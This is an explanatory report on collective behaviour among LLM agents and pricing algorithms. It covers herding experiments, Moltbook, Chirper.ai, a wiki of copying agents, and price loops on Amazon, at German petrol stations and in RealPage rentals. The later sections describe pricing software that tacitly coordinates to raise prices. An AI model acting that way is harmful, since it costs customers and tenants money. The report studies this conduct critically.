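The model followed a rule somewhere between a fixed fraction and a fixed number. It is unclear why, but perhaps twenty supporters look more impressive than two. That would be reasonable if most of the contacts who have not shared a post have never seen it, though nothing in the prompt indicates this. Evidence on people is mixed. Skype users' thresholds, measured as fractions, did not seem to depend on how many contacts they had, while well-connected Twitter users were less likely to share any given message.

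Agents with many contacts also get more chances to share. In the simulated network, an agent that declines a post decides again whenever another of its contacts shares it. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

If an agent had a 10% chance of sharing at each exposure, the probability that it had shared would be 19% after 2 exposures and 88% after 20. So even if the model's answer depended only on the fraction, 20 of 100 would have a much greater effect than 2 of 10.

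### Predicting the cascade from one agent

Baumann and Starnini then ran populations of 1,000 agents on three kinds of network. The first was a sparse random network in which agents had 2 contacts on average, and the second was a denser random network in which they had 5. In the third, agents had about 6 contacts on average, but most had only 3 to 5 while a few hubs had far more. At the start of each run, a randomly chosen share of agents, called seeds, shared a post.

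Both the network and the post affected how far a cascade spread. In the network with hubs, the share of agents that had to be seeded for a post to reach at least half of the population ranged from 5.6% to 14.7%, depending on the post. On the sparse network, the gun-rights post could jump from 1.6% of agents to about 73%, while the reach of the other posts grew only in step with the number of seeds.

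Watts's theory explains the jump. A cascade can grow from very few seeds only if each new sharer produces, on average, at least one more. In the sparse network, an agent reached through a link has on average two other contacts, so roughly half of the agents who see a single sharer must share too for a cascade to grow. An agent with three contacts, one of whom had shared, passed on the gun-rights post 82% of the time and each of the other posts at most 23% of the time. Averaged over the network, the gun-rights post nearly met the condition and the others fell far short.

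To predict the whole curve, the team used mean-field theory. Let ρ₀ be the share of seeds and q the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared. Then

q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) Σₖ qₖ A(k, q)

The first term covers links that lead to a seed. In the second, qₖ is the probability that a link leads to an agent with k contacts, which gives hubs extra weight because more links lead to them. A(k, q) is the probability that such an agent shares if each of its other k − 1 contacts has shared with probability q. It is the average of F over the possible numbers of sharers. The calculation starts at q = 0 and repeats until q stops changing, which marks the end of the cascade. A similar average over all agents then gives the cascade's final size.

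The theory, using the measured responses, closely predicted the cascades in the real LLM populations on all three networks, including whether a post took off and how many seeds it needed. Its predictions were much worse when it used an average response that ignored the number of contacts. For the network with hubs, this version predicted that cascades would take off from almost no seeds, but in the full simulations they took off only when several per cent of the agents were seeds.

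That average is a fairly weak baseline. It gives every number of contacts the same weight, so in the network with hubs, the 11% of agents with ten or more contacts account for 94% of the average. With more sensible weights, the error was still at least 2.9 percentage points in every case. Baumann and Starnini also tried using the response measured in one large group, as earlier work on majority-following and the tanh rule had done, but this failed too. Everything spread when they treated that response as depending on the fraction of sharers, and almost nothing did when they treated it as depending on the number.

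Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that this success is less surprising than it may sound, because the agents had no memory and f covers everything they could respond to. The predictions should therefore have been almost exact, but two posts, the one on defunding the police and one of those on migration, spread slightly earlier than predicted. Small errors in the measured probabilities are a plausible cause, because the network amplifies them near a tipping point.

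The method also takes about two million queries per post. Running a full cascade directly on the network with hubs takes at most about 6,000, one for each time an agent sees another contact share, so the same number of queries could run more than 300 cascades. The method is useful for comparing many networks or many placements of seeds, since the same responses work for all of them.

All of these results come from one small model, one prompt and four posts. Agents on a forum such as Moltbook respond to much more, and the measurement would have to include all of it.

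It also matters that f records how an agent responds to others, not just how often it acts. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows why with an example of two players who each choose 0 or 1 at random and want to match. In a second round, the first player repeats its choice. If the second player sees that choice and copies it, they always match, and if it does the opposite, they never do. Each player chooses 1 half the time in both cases, so the individual rates are the same even though the group outcomes are opposite.

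Zheng and colleagues also tested LLMs on 30 experiments based on classic studies of people. The best model scored 0.847 when asked to predict directly whether a change would raise or lower a group outcome. When LLM agents acted out the experiments instead, the best score was 0.453. This is a further reason not to use LLM agents as stand-ins for people, even when the model can correctly predict how people behave.

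### When LLMs ignored the crowd

A laboratory task based on private signals gave nearly the opposite result to the song experiment. Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino (2009) first ran it with 32 finance professionals in London. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. The task is framed as trading but is similar to the gadget problem.

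An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Players see the earlier trades and say what they would do after each of two possible private signals. A white signal points to 100 and a blue one to 0, and each is right 70% of the time. A player who would buy on white and sell on blue is following the private signal. A player who would buy on either signal, after others have mostly bought, is herding.

In the first version, the price moves after every trade to reflect what the trade revealed, so following one's signal is always best. The LLMs did so in 61% of decisions on average, against 46% for the professionals. The models ranged from 98% for Llama 3 to 37% for Claude 3.5, and two of the four scored below the professionals. But none of the models ever herded. When they traded the same way whatever their signal, they went against the crowd.

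In the second version, the price reacts too slowly, and herding is sometimes the best choice. The LLMs followed their signal 97% of the time and the professionals 51%. Herding was optimal in 37% of the LLMs' decisions, but they never did it. The professionals could have herded optimally in about 40% of their decisions but did so in only about 4%.

Hansen and Lee also ran a fixed-price version, which is the closest to the classic cascade. In it, herding is optimal once there are two more buyers than sellers, or two more sellers than buyers. This was true in 38% of decisions. The models still followed their own signal more than 99% of the time. The original fixed-price experiment used students, so there are no figures for professionals.

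*Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites a review of many studies, which found that people in such experiments also rely on their own signal more than they should. The LLMs did so to an extreme degree.

The models' explanations show how this happened. In one round, after four purchases and one sale, the price was 62, and Claude 3.7 had to say what it would do if it received a blue signal. It calculated a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, valued it at 30 and chose to sell. But the earlier trades and a blue signal together implied a value of about 83. In nearly two thirds of the explanations, the models valued the asset from the signal alone. These may not be the real reasons for their decisions, but they are consistent with the trades.

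Such stubbornness costs the individual money but helps anyone who reads the record. If every agent acts on its own signal, each action adds new information, which stops happening in a classic cascade.

Model strength is unlikely to explain why LLMs followed the crowd when choosing songs but not when trading. The trading experiment used older models, and in the song experiment it was the weaker models that herded more. Differences between the tasks seem more important. The trading prompt gave the exact reliability of each signal and asked what the agent would do after each colour, which encourages a textbook calculation from the signal. An agent choosing among 48 unfamiliar titles has no comparable private evidence, but it sees a clear count beside every option. There was also no correct song, so agents lost nothing by following the others. Finally, each trading round had only eight turns,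 far too few to show the slow build-up that 720 agents can produce.

Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time in the same models, so their relative importance is unknown. But instructions clearly matter. When Hansen and Lee told the models each time herding was optimal, the models herded optimally in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average profit nearly quadrupled.

Even the models' tendency to follow their private signals depended on how the prompt presented them. In a variant of the second version, the models followed their signal in 99% of decisions when green stood for good news and red for bad. When the colours were swapped, they followed it in 51%, and Claude 3.5 made the wrong trade every time.

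## What happened on social networks populated by AI agents

Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, has been running since late January 2026, whereas a laboratory cascade ends when the experimenter stops the program. Its agents belong to thousands of different people. As on Reddit, they post in topic communities (called submolts), comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down.

An owner takes part by installing OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent on the owner's hardware using a language model the owner chooses. Two text files guide the agent. SOUL.md describes its personality. SKILL.md, which Moltbook supplies, explains how to use the site, sets a minimum of four hours between check-ins and suggests topics. At each check-in, the agent reads some posts, decides whether to write anything and goes dormant again. It can also respond immediately if another agent mentions it.

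Owners can steer an agent by rewriting its personality file or by telling it what to post at any time. Li recounts that in the first days, a security hole also let people post directly under any agent's name.

The site's 1.5 million registered accounts greatly overstate how many agents use it. The security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people behind them, an average of 88 accounts each. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments up to 6 October and found that only 184,909 agents, about 12% of those registered, had ever written anything. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen to less than a tenth of that. The site still gets about 10,000 new posts a day, but only a few tens of new agents.

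### Who was writing

Li's timing method classes accounts by how irregularly they post. In these three invented examples, a ratio of standard deviation to mean below 0.5 counts as autonomous and one above 1.0 as human-influenced:

| Account | Gaps between posts (hours) | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5, 4, 4 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2, 17 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 1.53 |
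| C | 4, 12, 4, 20, 8 | 9.6 | 6.0 | 0.62 |

Account A runs on a timer. Account B has the same average gap, but it posts in a burst and then goes quiet until the next day, as you would expect if a person were prompting it. Account C is as automatic as A, but it doesn't post every time it checks in, which is every four hours, so the method doesn't class it as autonomous. If an agent posts at a random share p of its check-ins, its ratio tends towards √(1 − p), which is 0.5 for an agent that posts three times out of four and 0.9 for one that posts one time in five. The method therefore probably misses many autonomous agents.

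The accounts that Li did class as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, although checking in every four hours and posting once each time would give only six posts. Posting twice per check-in would not explain this, since alternating short and long gaps give a ratio of about 1. Many of these accounts probably ran on faster timers or scripts that their owners had set up.

The method cannot classify the 82% of accounts with fewer than five posts, and the evidence for it has weakened. In a version dated 7 February, Li reported that irregular accounts also posted more promotional content and more often had owners with no followers on Twitter. Both links disappeared in a version five days later, which used more data and a revised measure. The main remaining check is the 44-hour shutdown, but Li says in one place that human-run accounts came back first and in another that automatic ones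 did.

Moltbook became famous for agents that, within days of its launch, claimed to be conscious, founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. Li traced six such themes to the first account that posted about each. Consciousness, the religion and cryptocurrency promotion began with accounts that posted at irregular intervals, and the manifestos began with one in the middle range, at 0.88. The timing evidence was inconclusive for the other two. Li concludes that people drove most of the stories, partly because none of them began with a clearly autonomous account.

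That last fact is weak evidence, because only 15.3% of the accounts Li could classify were autonomous. Four of those accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

Li's second argument is that the manifestos fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% after it, when owners had to log their agents in again. This is suggestive, but the mix of posts was also changing in other ways, and promotional content rose from 20% to 28%. Stronger evidence comes from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, who traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to people's marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site.

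One of the six themes can be explained more simply by a shared prompt. Before the shutdown, 17.2% of posts contained phrases such as "my human". SKILL.md had suggested that every agent "share something you helped your human with today", so agents could have developed this habit without copying one another.

What looks like group activity can also come from one person. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of those in Li's first collection, and posted nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li infers that one operator ran all four.

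### Heavy tails and fading attention

De Marzo and colleagues asked whether activity on Moltbook follows the same statistical patterns as activity on human forums. They first removed 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded. Those posts contained about half of the comments the researchers had stored.

Activity on Moltbook resembles activity on human social networks in many ways. Its distributions are heavy-tailed, meaning most posts and communities get very little attention and a few get an enormous amount. By the fitted curve, posts with at least 1,000 comments were about 17 times rarer than posts with at least 100. On Reddit they are about 5 to 8 times rarer, so very long discussions are somewhat less common on Moltbook.

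The team measured attention by calculating the percentage growth in a post's total comments every half hour. This growth fell roughly as 1/t, where t is the post's age. It would fall that way even if comments arrived at a steady rate, because the total would double between the first hour and the second but grow by only a tenth between the tenth and the eleventh. The result therefore doesn't support the team's conclusion that a ten-hour-old post receives comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Attention did fade, however, since the measured decline was a little steeper than 1/t and most posts received their last comment within a few hours.

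The agents differ most clearly from people in how upvotes grow with the length of a discussion. On Reddit, upvotes grow in proportion to the number of comments, so a discussion ten times as long has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, upvotes grow with the number of comments to the power 0.79, so a discussion ten times as long has only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues tested four possible explanations: more downvotes on long discussions, votes that stop arriving before comments do, the author's standing, and contentious content. None accounted for the gap, and its cause is still unknown.

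The team attributes the regularities to agents that follow majorities and favour popular content. But heavy tails can also arise without social influence. Suppose ten independent factors, such as topic, time of day and title length, are each equally likely to double or halve a post's comment count. A typical post has five doublings and five halvings, which cancel. One post in 1,024 has ten doublings and gets 1,024 times as many comments as the typical post. Factors that multiply like this produce roughly a lognormal distribution, and over the full eight months a lognormal fitted the comment counts better than a pure power law.

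Heavy tails can also come from interaction between agents that learn nothing. The best evidence is from a small public wiki, where agents that OpenAI was testing left notes for one another in June 2026. Each agent ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses 5,929 edits made under 1,201 usernames. Unusually, the record shows the information each agent could have seen before it wrote, which was the page it was editing and a list of the latest edits across the wiki.

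A simple model reproduced the crowding. Each time a simulated agent needs a new place to write, it creates a page with 26% probability. Otherwise, it picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on the page it changed.

| Agents that met on a page | Share of pages, model | Share of pages, record |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 19% | 21% |
| At least 10 | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| At least 20 | 2.8% | 3.1% |
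| At least 40 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The crowding comes from the list, because writing on a page puts it back at the top, where the next agent is more likely to pick it. Among pages with similar numbers of past authors, a page with ten lines in the list was about eight times as likely to be chosen as a page with one. The number of past authors mattered much less, and once a page had a few, additional authors made no difference to its chances.

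This is a feedback loop, and so a group effect, but it doesn't change any of the agents. A forum can therefore have a few hugely popular threads even if its members never change what they write in response to each other.

### Did the agents change each other?

Li and colleagues (not the Li who developed the timing method) tested for such changes on Moltbook. They used software that turns each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so they could measure the distance d between posts or between averages of several posts.

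Their first test concerned votes. They took ten consecutive posts by one agent, averaged the three with the highest scores ("best") and the three with the lowest ("worst"), and then looked at the agent's next ten posts. The net progress is

NP = [d(next, worst) − d(now, worst)] − [d(next, best) − d(now, best)]

The measure is positive if the agent moved away from what was unpopular and towards what was popular. For comparison, the team shuffled the scores among the ten posts and recalculated the measure. The real and shuffled results were both centred on zero and overlapped almost completely.

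In the second test, the team checked whether an agent's posts became more like someone else's post after the agent commented on it. They compared the agent's 20 posts before the comment with its 20 posts after, using random posts from the same day as a baseline. The average change was again close to zero. No lasting leaders emerged either, since the accounts at the centre of the comment network changed from day to day.

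Both tests are well designed because they have a baseline, but they cover an unusual group. The comment test includes only agents with at least 40 posts, while the average Moltbook agent wrote about seven in the first month. The measure also describes the overall meaning of posts, so it could easily miss an agent that had picked up a name or a way of formatting numbers.

A second team reports the opposite result for votes. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected data on 148,335 agents from the site's first month. They found that popular agents posted more after their most upvoted post, and that 71% of the 9,214 agents they could test moved further from their stated personalities. Average similarity to the personality description fell from 0.345 before the most upvoted post to 0.256 after it.

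Neither finding is good evidence that votes changed behaviour. Agents with the highest standing on the site made about 60% of their posts after their most upvoted one, compared with about 35% for agents in the middle of the ranking. If the most upvoted post were equally likely to fall anywhere in an agent's history, an agent with 100 posts would on average make about half of them after it, and an agent with three posts would make a third. Only the highest-ranked agents clearly exceeded the share expected by chance, and their most upvoted posts may have come early because the audience was largest during the launch.

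The personality result has a similar problem. Agents drifted away from their descriptions over time anyway. Also, 57% of all posts in the record, and 96% of those on 9 February, were machine-formatted messages for minting a crypto token. Unless the calculation excludes these posts, an agent that started minting after its best post would seem to have lost its personality. The shuffled scores in the study by Li and colleagues avoid both problems, so their null result is more convincing.

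The minting produced 356,389 posts in one day. It may be the largest case of agents acting alike on Moltbook, but owners who wanted tokens could have separately given their agents the same instruction, and the record isn't enough to tell that apart from imitation.

Some agents did react to the flood. Feng and colleagues found 886 different posts discussing it, including 305 complaints, some of them in communities that the minting had not reached. Hostility also clustered within threads, with 13.7% of comments being hostile under hostile posts, compared with 3.6% under other posts. The hostility could have spread from posts to comments, or certain topics could provoke every agent that reads about them.

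The agents had few chances to influence each other through conversation. About two thirds of posts received no comments, and only 2.9% of the links between agents were mutual.

### Phrases that spread and agents that collaborate

In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) identified 10,323 cascades in three weeks of Moltbook data on 90,704 agents. The cascades included 8.6 million adoptions in total, an average of about 830 each.

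They define a cascade very broadly, as any phrase of two to five words that at least two agents used, and count the earliest user as the source. Even a common term like "language model" qualifies. Agents that share a model or a SKILL.md file will often use the same phrases without having read each other, and the data don't show which model each agent ran on.

The results on exposure fit this explanation at least as well as they fit contagion. In one analysis, the chance of adopting a phrase rose with the first few exposures and then levelled off. In another, each additional exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. Yee and Koh interpret the pattern as saturation, but it could also arise because agents that would have used a phrase anyway tend to do so early, so those that go on accumulating exposures are mostly agents with no use for it.

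Only 164 of 60,045 technical threads met the study's definition of collaboration, which required at least three agents, five comments and half an hour of discussion. Of those 164 threads, 6.7% succeeded. As a group, the 164 threads scored 0.88 standard deviations lower than similar threads with a single agent.

That gap probably reflects the scoring more than the teamwork. Code, tests and valid syntax make up 70% of the score, and success requires at least 50%, so a group that solved a problem entirely in words would fail. Yee and Koh also note that threads with several agents may have dealt with harder problems.

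### A year on Chirper.ai

The strongest claim of influence comes from Chirper.ai, an older site that opened in April 2023 and resembles X, but with LLM agents as its only users. A person writes a short description of a character, called a backstory, and the platform's software controls what the character posts and whom it follows. Each agent has a memory of its past posts and actions. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) names ChatGPT as the language model behind the site in its first months, and *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a pool of LLM variants over the year to April 2024.

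In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) studied 32,000 agents and 7 million English posts from about a year of activity on Chirper.ai. Posts by agents in the same community were 1.22 times as similar to each other as to posts by randomly chosen outsiders. Much of this similarity probably existed before the agents connected, because they were 1.91 times as likely to follow agents who were already similar to them, a tendency called homophily. Political homophily was weaker among the agents than in a human network, at 0.13 against 0.58 on one measure.

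Hashemi and Macy looked for influence by tracking how similar connected agents were as their connection aged. Similarity rose about sixfold in a year. It also rose among 4,805 agents that never had a backstory, so their own backstories cannot explain the rise.

They call this consistent with social influence, but say their work is descriptive rather than causal. The main rival explanation is that the whole site drifted towards one style. A change in the pool of models would cause such a drift, and agents repeatedly rereading their own old posts might too. The site's posts became easier for detection software to recognise as AI-written over time, which is some evidence of drift.

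Comparing neighbours with unconnected agents shows how much of a rise in similarity is general drift. Suppose that similarity between neighbours rose from 0.05 to 0.30 while similarity between unconnected agents rose from 0.04 to 0.28 (these figures are invented). Nearly all of the increase between neighbours would then be general drift, even though their similarity rose sixfold.

Hashemi and Macy also predicted an agent's political leaning better from its backstory and its neighbours together (a score of 69 out of 100) than from its backstory alone (64), though homophily would produce that improvement too.

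### Copying where the record shows what agents could see

The wiki is more informative than either social network because agents on different pages saw different things. De Marzo and colleagues picked 17 cases in which two forms competed for the same job, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of the test, or "1,234" and "1234". They then checked which form an agent chose the first time it needed one. If ρ is the share of form A already on the page, the probability of choosing A was close to

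P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)·ρ

Here μ_A is the probability that an agent writes A when it sees only B, and μ_B is the probability that it writes B when it sees only A. Their sum, which measures the agent's own habits, averaged 0.09 for terms coined on the wiki, 0.23 for near-synonyms and 0.28 for typographic habits such as capital letters. Otherwise, agents copied A and B in proportion to what they saw.

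The sum of the two habits determines how long the first writer's choice lasts. By this rule, a page that opens with one coined term and collects 100 uses keeps about 68% of its initial bias toward that term. For typographic habits, the figure is about 30%, because each new agent brings the same preference from its training. Proportional copying does not enlarge a majority, as following the majority does in laboratory votes, so the pages don't all adopt one form. Instead, each page becomes fairly consistent but differs from the next.

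Agents on one page were usually working on the same task, so the task's wording may have pushed them towards the same form. This could well explain the shared number formats, but it is a weaker explanation for coined terms and is hard to apply to usernames. Agents built their usernames from pieces of recent ones, and the fashion changed from "Watcher" on 17 June to "Scout" on 20 June. A fixed preference in the model would not change that quickly. The record shows only what agents could have read, not what they read, but chance is a poor explanation for a match this close.

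### Separating influence from shared prompts and models

There is now good evidence for two group effects among LLM agents outside the lab. A list of recent edits drew agents to a few pages, and copying gave those pages local conventions. The evidence for both effects comes from one short episode on one wiki. Moltbook and Chirper.ai provide much more evidence, but it doesn't establish what caused the agents' behaviour, mainly because nobody outside the companies knows what each agent was told and shown.

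Influence between agents would be much easier to detect if logs recorded the model version, the full prompt and the posts on display at every check-in. Researchers could then compare two agents with the same model and similar instructions, one of which checked in five minutes before a popular post appeared and the other five minutes after. Only the second agent would have seen the post, for reasons unrelated to either agent, so a difference in what they wrote next would be evidence of influence.

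A cleaner test would be an experiment in which the operator invents pairs of equally suitable terms for a new feature of the site and randomly chooses which of the two each agent sees. Shared models and prompts would affect both groups equally, so any consistent difference in the terms they later used would have to come from what they saw.

This would measure influence on individual agents, but not whether that influence changes the outcome for the population as a whole. To measure that, the operator would have to divide the agents into separate feeds, as in the song experiment, and include some agents that see no one else's posts. Moltbook now has fewer than about 12,400 active agents a week, so ten feeds would have at most about 1,200 each.

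## Pricing algorithms that react to each other in real markets

Online prices are easier to study than forum activity, where it is hard to tell who influenced whom because outsiders seldom know what each agent saw. Prices are public and numerical, and watching them for a few days can be enough to work out the rule behind them.

### A textbook for $23.7 million

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen followed the price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. As Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The sellers of the new copies were profnath and bordeebook. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Bordeebook had far more good ratings than profnath. Eisen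 guessed that it didn't have the book, and that if a customer chose it for its ratings, it would buy profnath's copy and resell it at a profit.

One full round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684, a rise of about 27%. Starting from $100, the number of rounds needed to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93 is

n = ln(236,987) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 52

or a little over seven weeks at one round a day. The rule fits the later prices almost exactly. On the second day that Eisen looked, bordeebook's price reached $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds give a figure within $50 of the peak. The day after the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook followed to $134.97.

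If seller A charges a times B's price and B charges b times A's, each round multiplies both prices by ab. They grow exponentially if ab is above 1 and shrink if below 1. Two sellers who each undercut the other by 1% halve their prices in about 35 rounds. A cost floor stops the fall and a price cap stops the rise, but neither of these sellers seems to have had a cap.

Each rule was harmless by itself. Against a rival with a fixed price of $100, profnath would have charged $99.83 and bordeebook $127.06. The loop also depended on only two new copies being for sale. If profnath's rule was to undercut the cheapest new copy, a third seller asking a fixed $150 would have kept profnath just below $150 and bordeebook at about $190.

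### Repricing software on Amazon

The economist Leon Musolff studied such programs more systematically in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (2025), using the prices of independent sellers on Amazon's marketplace. Sellers who began using repricing software cut their prices by 16.9% on average, and market prices fell by 9.7%, which is the downward loop and benefits customers.

Companies that supply pricing software have found a way to keep repeated undercutting from driving prices down to cost. Their software can use a "resetting" strategy, which raises the price at intervals in the hope that competitors will follow. For example, if two sellers have costs of $10 and take turns undercutting each other by $1, the price soon falls to about $10. But if one seller's program jumps back to $20 whenever the price reaches $12, the other program, still set to be $1 cheaper than its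 rival, goes up to $19. The price then cycles between $20 and $12 and averages about $16. This happens without any agreement between the sellers, and the second seller may not know that its undercutting rule can also raise its price.

Resetting worked when there were fewer than six serious competitors. In those markets, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%. A 9.7% fall followed by an 11.4% rise would leave prices in a single market almost where they began (0.903 × 1.114 = 1.006). Musolff measured the two effects on different sets of markets, though, so this calculation is only a rough guide to their relative size.

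A price reset fails if one important competitor keeps its price low, which is probably why the number of sellers matters. If each competitor independently has an invented 80% chance of following, the chance that every competitor follows is 80% with one competitor, 33% with five and 11% with ten.

Musolff's model predicts that the average price over a cycle will equal the monopoly price, the one that a single owner of all the shops would choose. In an appendix, Musolff proves that when one program only undercuts and the other resets, every equilibrium (a pair of settings that neither seller would want to change) produces the same path of prices. Both results are about the model. In the data, cycles were still rare, even though every product in the sample had at least one seller using repricing software. Musolff warns that cycles could become much more common if the available software stays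 as it is.

Coordination between programs need not hurt customers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, use Amazon data to argue that when shoppers find it hard to search, programs that set both advertising and prices may bring prices below the competitive level. The competitive price is the price sellers would set if each best responded to the others in a single round.

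### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public database, so software can track rivals' prices continuously. AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that adopting it raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, but only at stations with local competition.

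No public list shows which stations use the software, so the team inferred adoption from each station's pricing behaviour. Two of its members, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a summary with the same title. For each station, the team found the week of the sharpest change in each of four aspects of its pricing: how often it changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to rivals, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changes happened within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

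Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect margins. A good manager, for example, might both buy the software and run a more profitable station. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that a head office doesn't base its decision on conditions at one station. With this method, the team estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%.

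In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. Higher margins alone don't show that the programs affected each other, because better demand forecasts could raise them too. Comparing partial with full adoption helps to separate these explanations. If better forecasts were the only cause, a station should gain from the software whether or not its competitors had it.

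Estimates of this effect vary. A 2020 working paper by Assad put it at 28% for pairs of stations, and MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), an outline of a talk by Ershov, gives 30% for markets with two or three stations. An earlier version of the study, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), reports 38% for pairs, or 3.2 cents a litre, and no change in average margins where only one of the two stations had adopted algorithmic pricing.

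The team also found a plausible mechanism. Once every station in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing, stations became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a rise. Fast matching makes a price cut unprofitable. As an invented example, suppose two stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents a litre, and one cuts its price by 1 cent to sell 150 litres. It earns €2.50 an hour more until its rival matches the cut, and €1 an hour less afterwards. The initial gain covers seven and a half hours of lower margins if the rival takes three hours to match, but less than a quarter of an hour if the rival takes five minutes.

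In the 2021 version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. That delay would be consistent with programs slowly learning not to undercut each other, as learning programs do in some laboratory experiments. But most stations adopted in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so the evidence for higher margins comes from roughly the last six months. Any other change in the same markets in 2018 could account for part of the rise.

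The main weakness is that nobody observed adoption directly. The 2021 version used three habits instead of four to identify adopters, and classed about 30% of stations as adopters, compared with 20% in the later version. Random mistakes would usually make the effect look smaller than it is. Systematic mistakes are more worrying, because speed of response to rivals is one of the four habits. Two stations that began to watch each other more closely for some other reason could count as adopters, and their faster reactions would then look like a result of the software. However, this can't easily explain why the stations classed as adopters matched price cuts faster but not price rises.

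The team also doesn't know whose software each station used. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If both stations in a pair used the same program, their higher margins could come from its design or from data it pooled, rather than from two programs learning about each other. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software to settle this.

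Unlike the German study, *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) draws on a record of which Swedish stations used which software and when, from 2021 to 2023. Only a handful of stations used AI. They changed prices much more often, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, though they charged relatively more in the afternoon rush. This is consistent with the German result, because so few stations used AI that they would mostly have faced rivals without it, and in Germany margins also didn't rise when only one station in a market adopted AI. Fixed-rule programs were common in Sweden, and where a station had only one competitor within a ten-minute drive, algorithms responded to price cuts faster than people did.

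### One adviser for many landlords

Shared rental software can raise prices in a different way. The petrol stations' programs could watch each other's public prices, whereas many landlords send private data to one company and get advice back. The best-known supplier is RealPage. According to the allegations in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026), landlords told the company which flats were about to become free, what rents they charged and what discounts they offered. RealPage allegedly used this to recommend rents, and pressed property managers to accept its recommendations automatically.

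A common recommendation is what this report calls a shared cause. There is also a feedback loop, because the rents that landlords accept become data for the next recommendations. If a program advised every landlord to charge 1% more than its clients' average rent, and they all did, rents would rise by 1% a round with no change in demand. There is no evidence that RealPage's software followed such a rule, but the textbook shows how far a small multiplier can raise a price when it is applied repeatedly.

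A shared adviser can also raise rents without any loop, simply by taking account of what one landlord's rent does for another. Suppose there are two landlords and ignore their costs. If landlord 1 charges p₁ and landlord 2 charges p₂, the first lets 300 − 0.2p₁ + 0.1p₂ flats, and the second's demand is the mirror image. A landlord who cares only about its own income will charge $1,000 if the other does, and each lets 200 flats. Now let the software give weight λ to the other landlord's income, where 0 means none and 1 means as much as one's own. Both rents become

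p = 300 / (0.3 − 0.1λ)

At λ = 0.2, the rent is about $1,071 and each landlord lets 193 flats. At λ = 1, the landlords act as one company, charge $1,500 and let 150 flats each.

There is some evidence that this has happened in rental housing. Calder-Wang and Kim found that a common pricing algorithm there "internalises competitors' profits", according to *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026), a study of software that bids for batteries in electricity markets. In the example above, that means λ is greater than zero.

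The other explanation is that the software has better information about the market. When demand is strong, a program with good data will raise all its clients' rents together, even if each landlord acts only in its own interest. Rising rents in buildings that use the software are therefore poor evidence of coordination. Occupancy is more informative, since in the example coordination leaves more flats empty, while rising demand normally doesn't. The electricity study argues that the risk exists wherever competitors let a shared supplier make their frequent decisions, because the supplier turns common information into correlated conduct. This doesn't establish how much of a given rise in rents is due to coordination.

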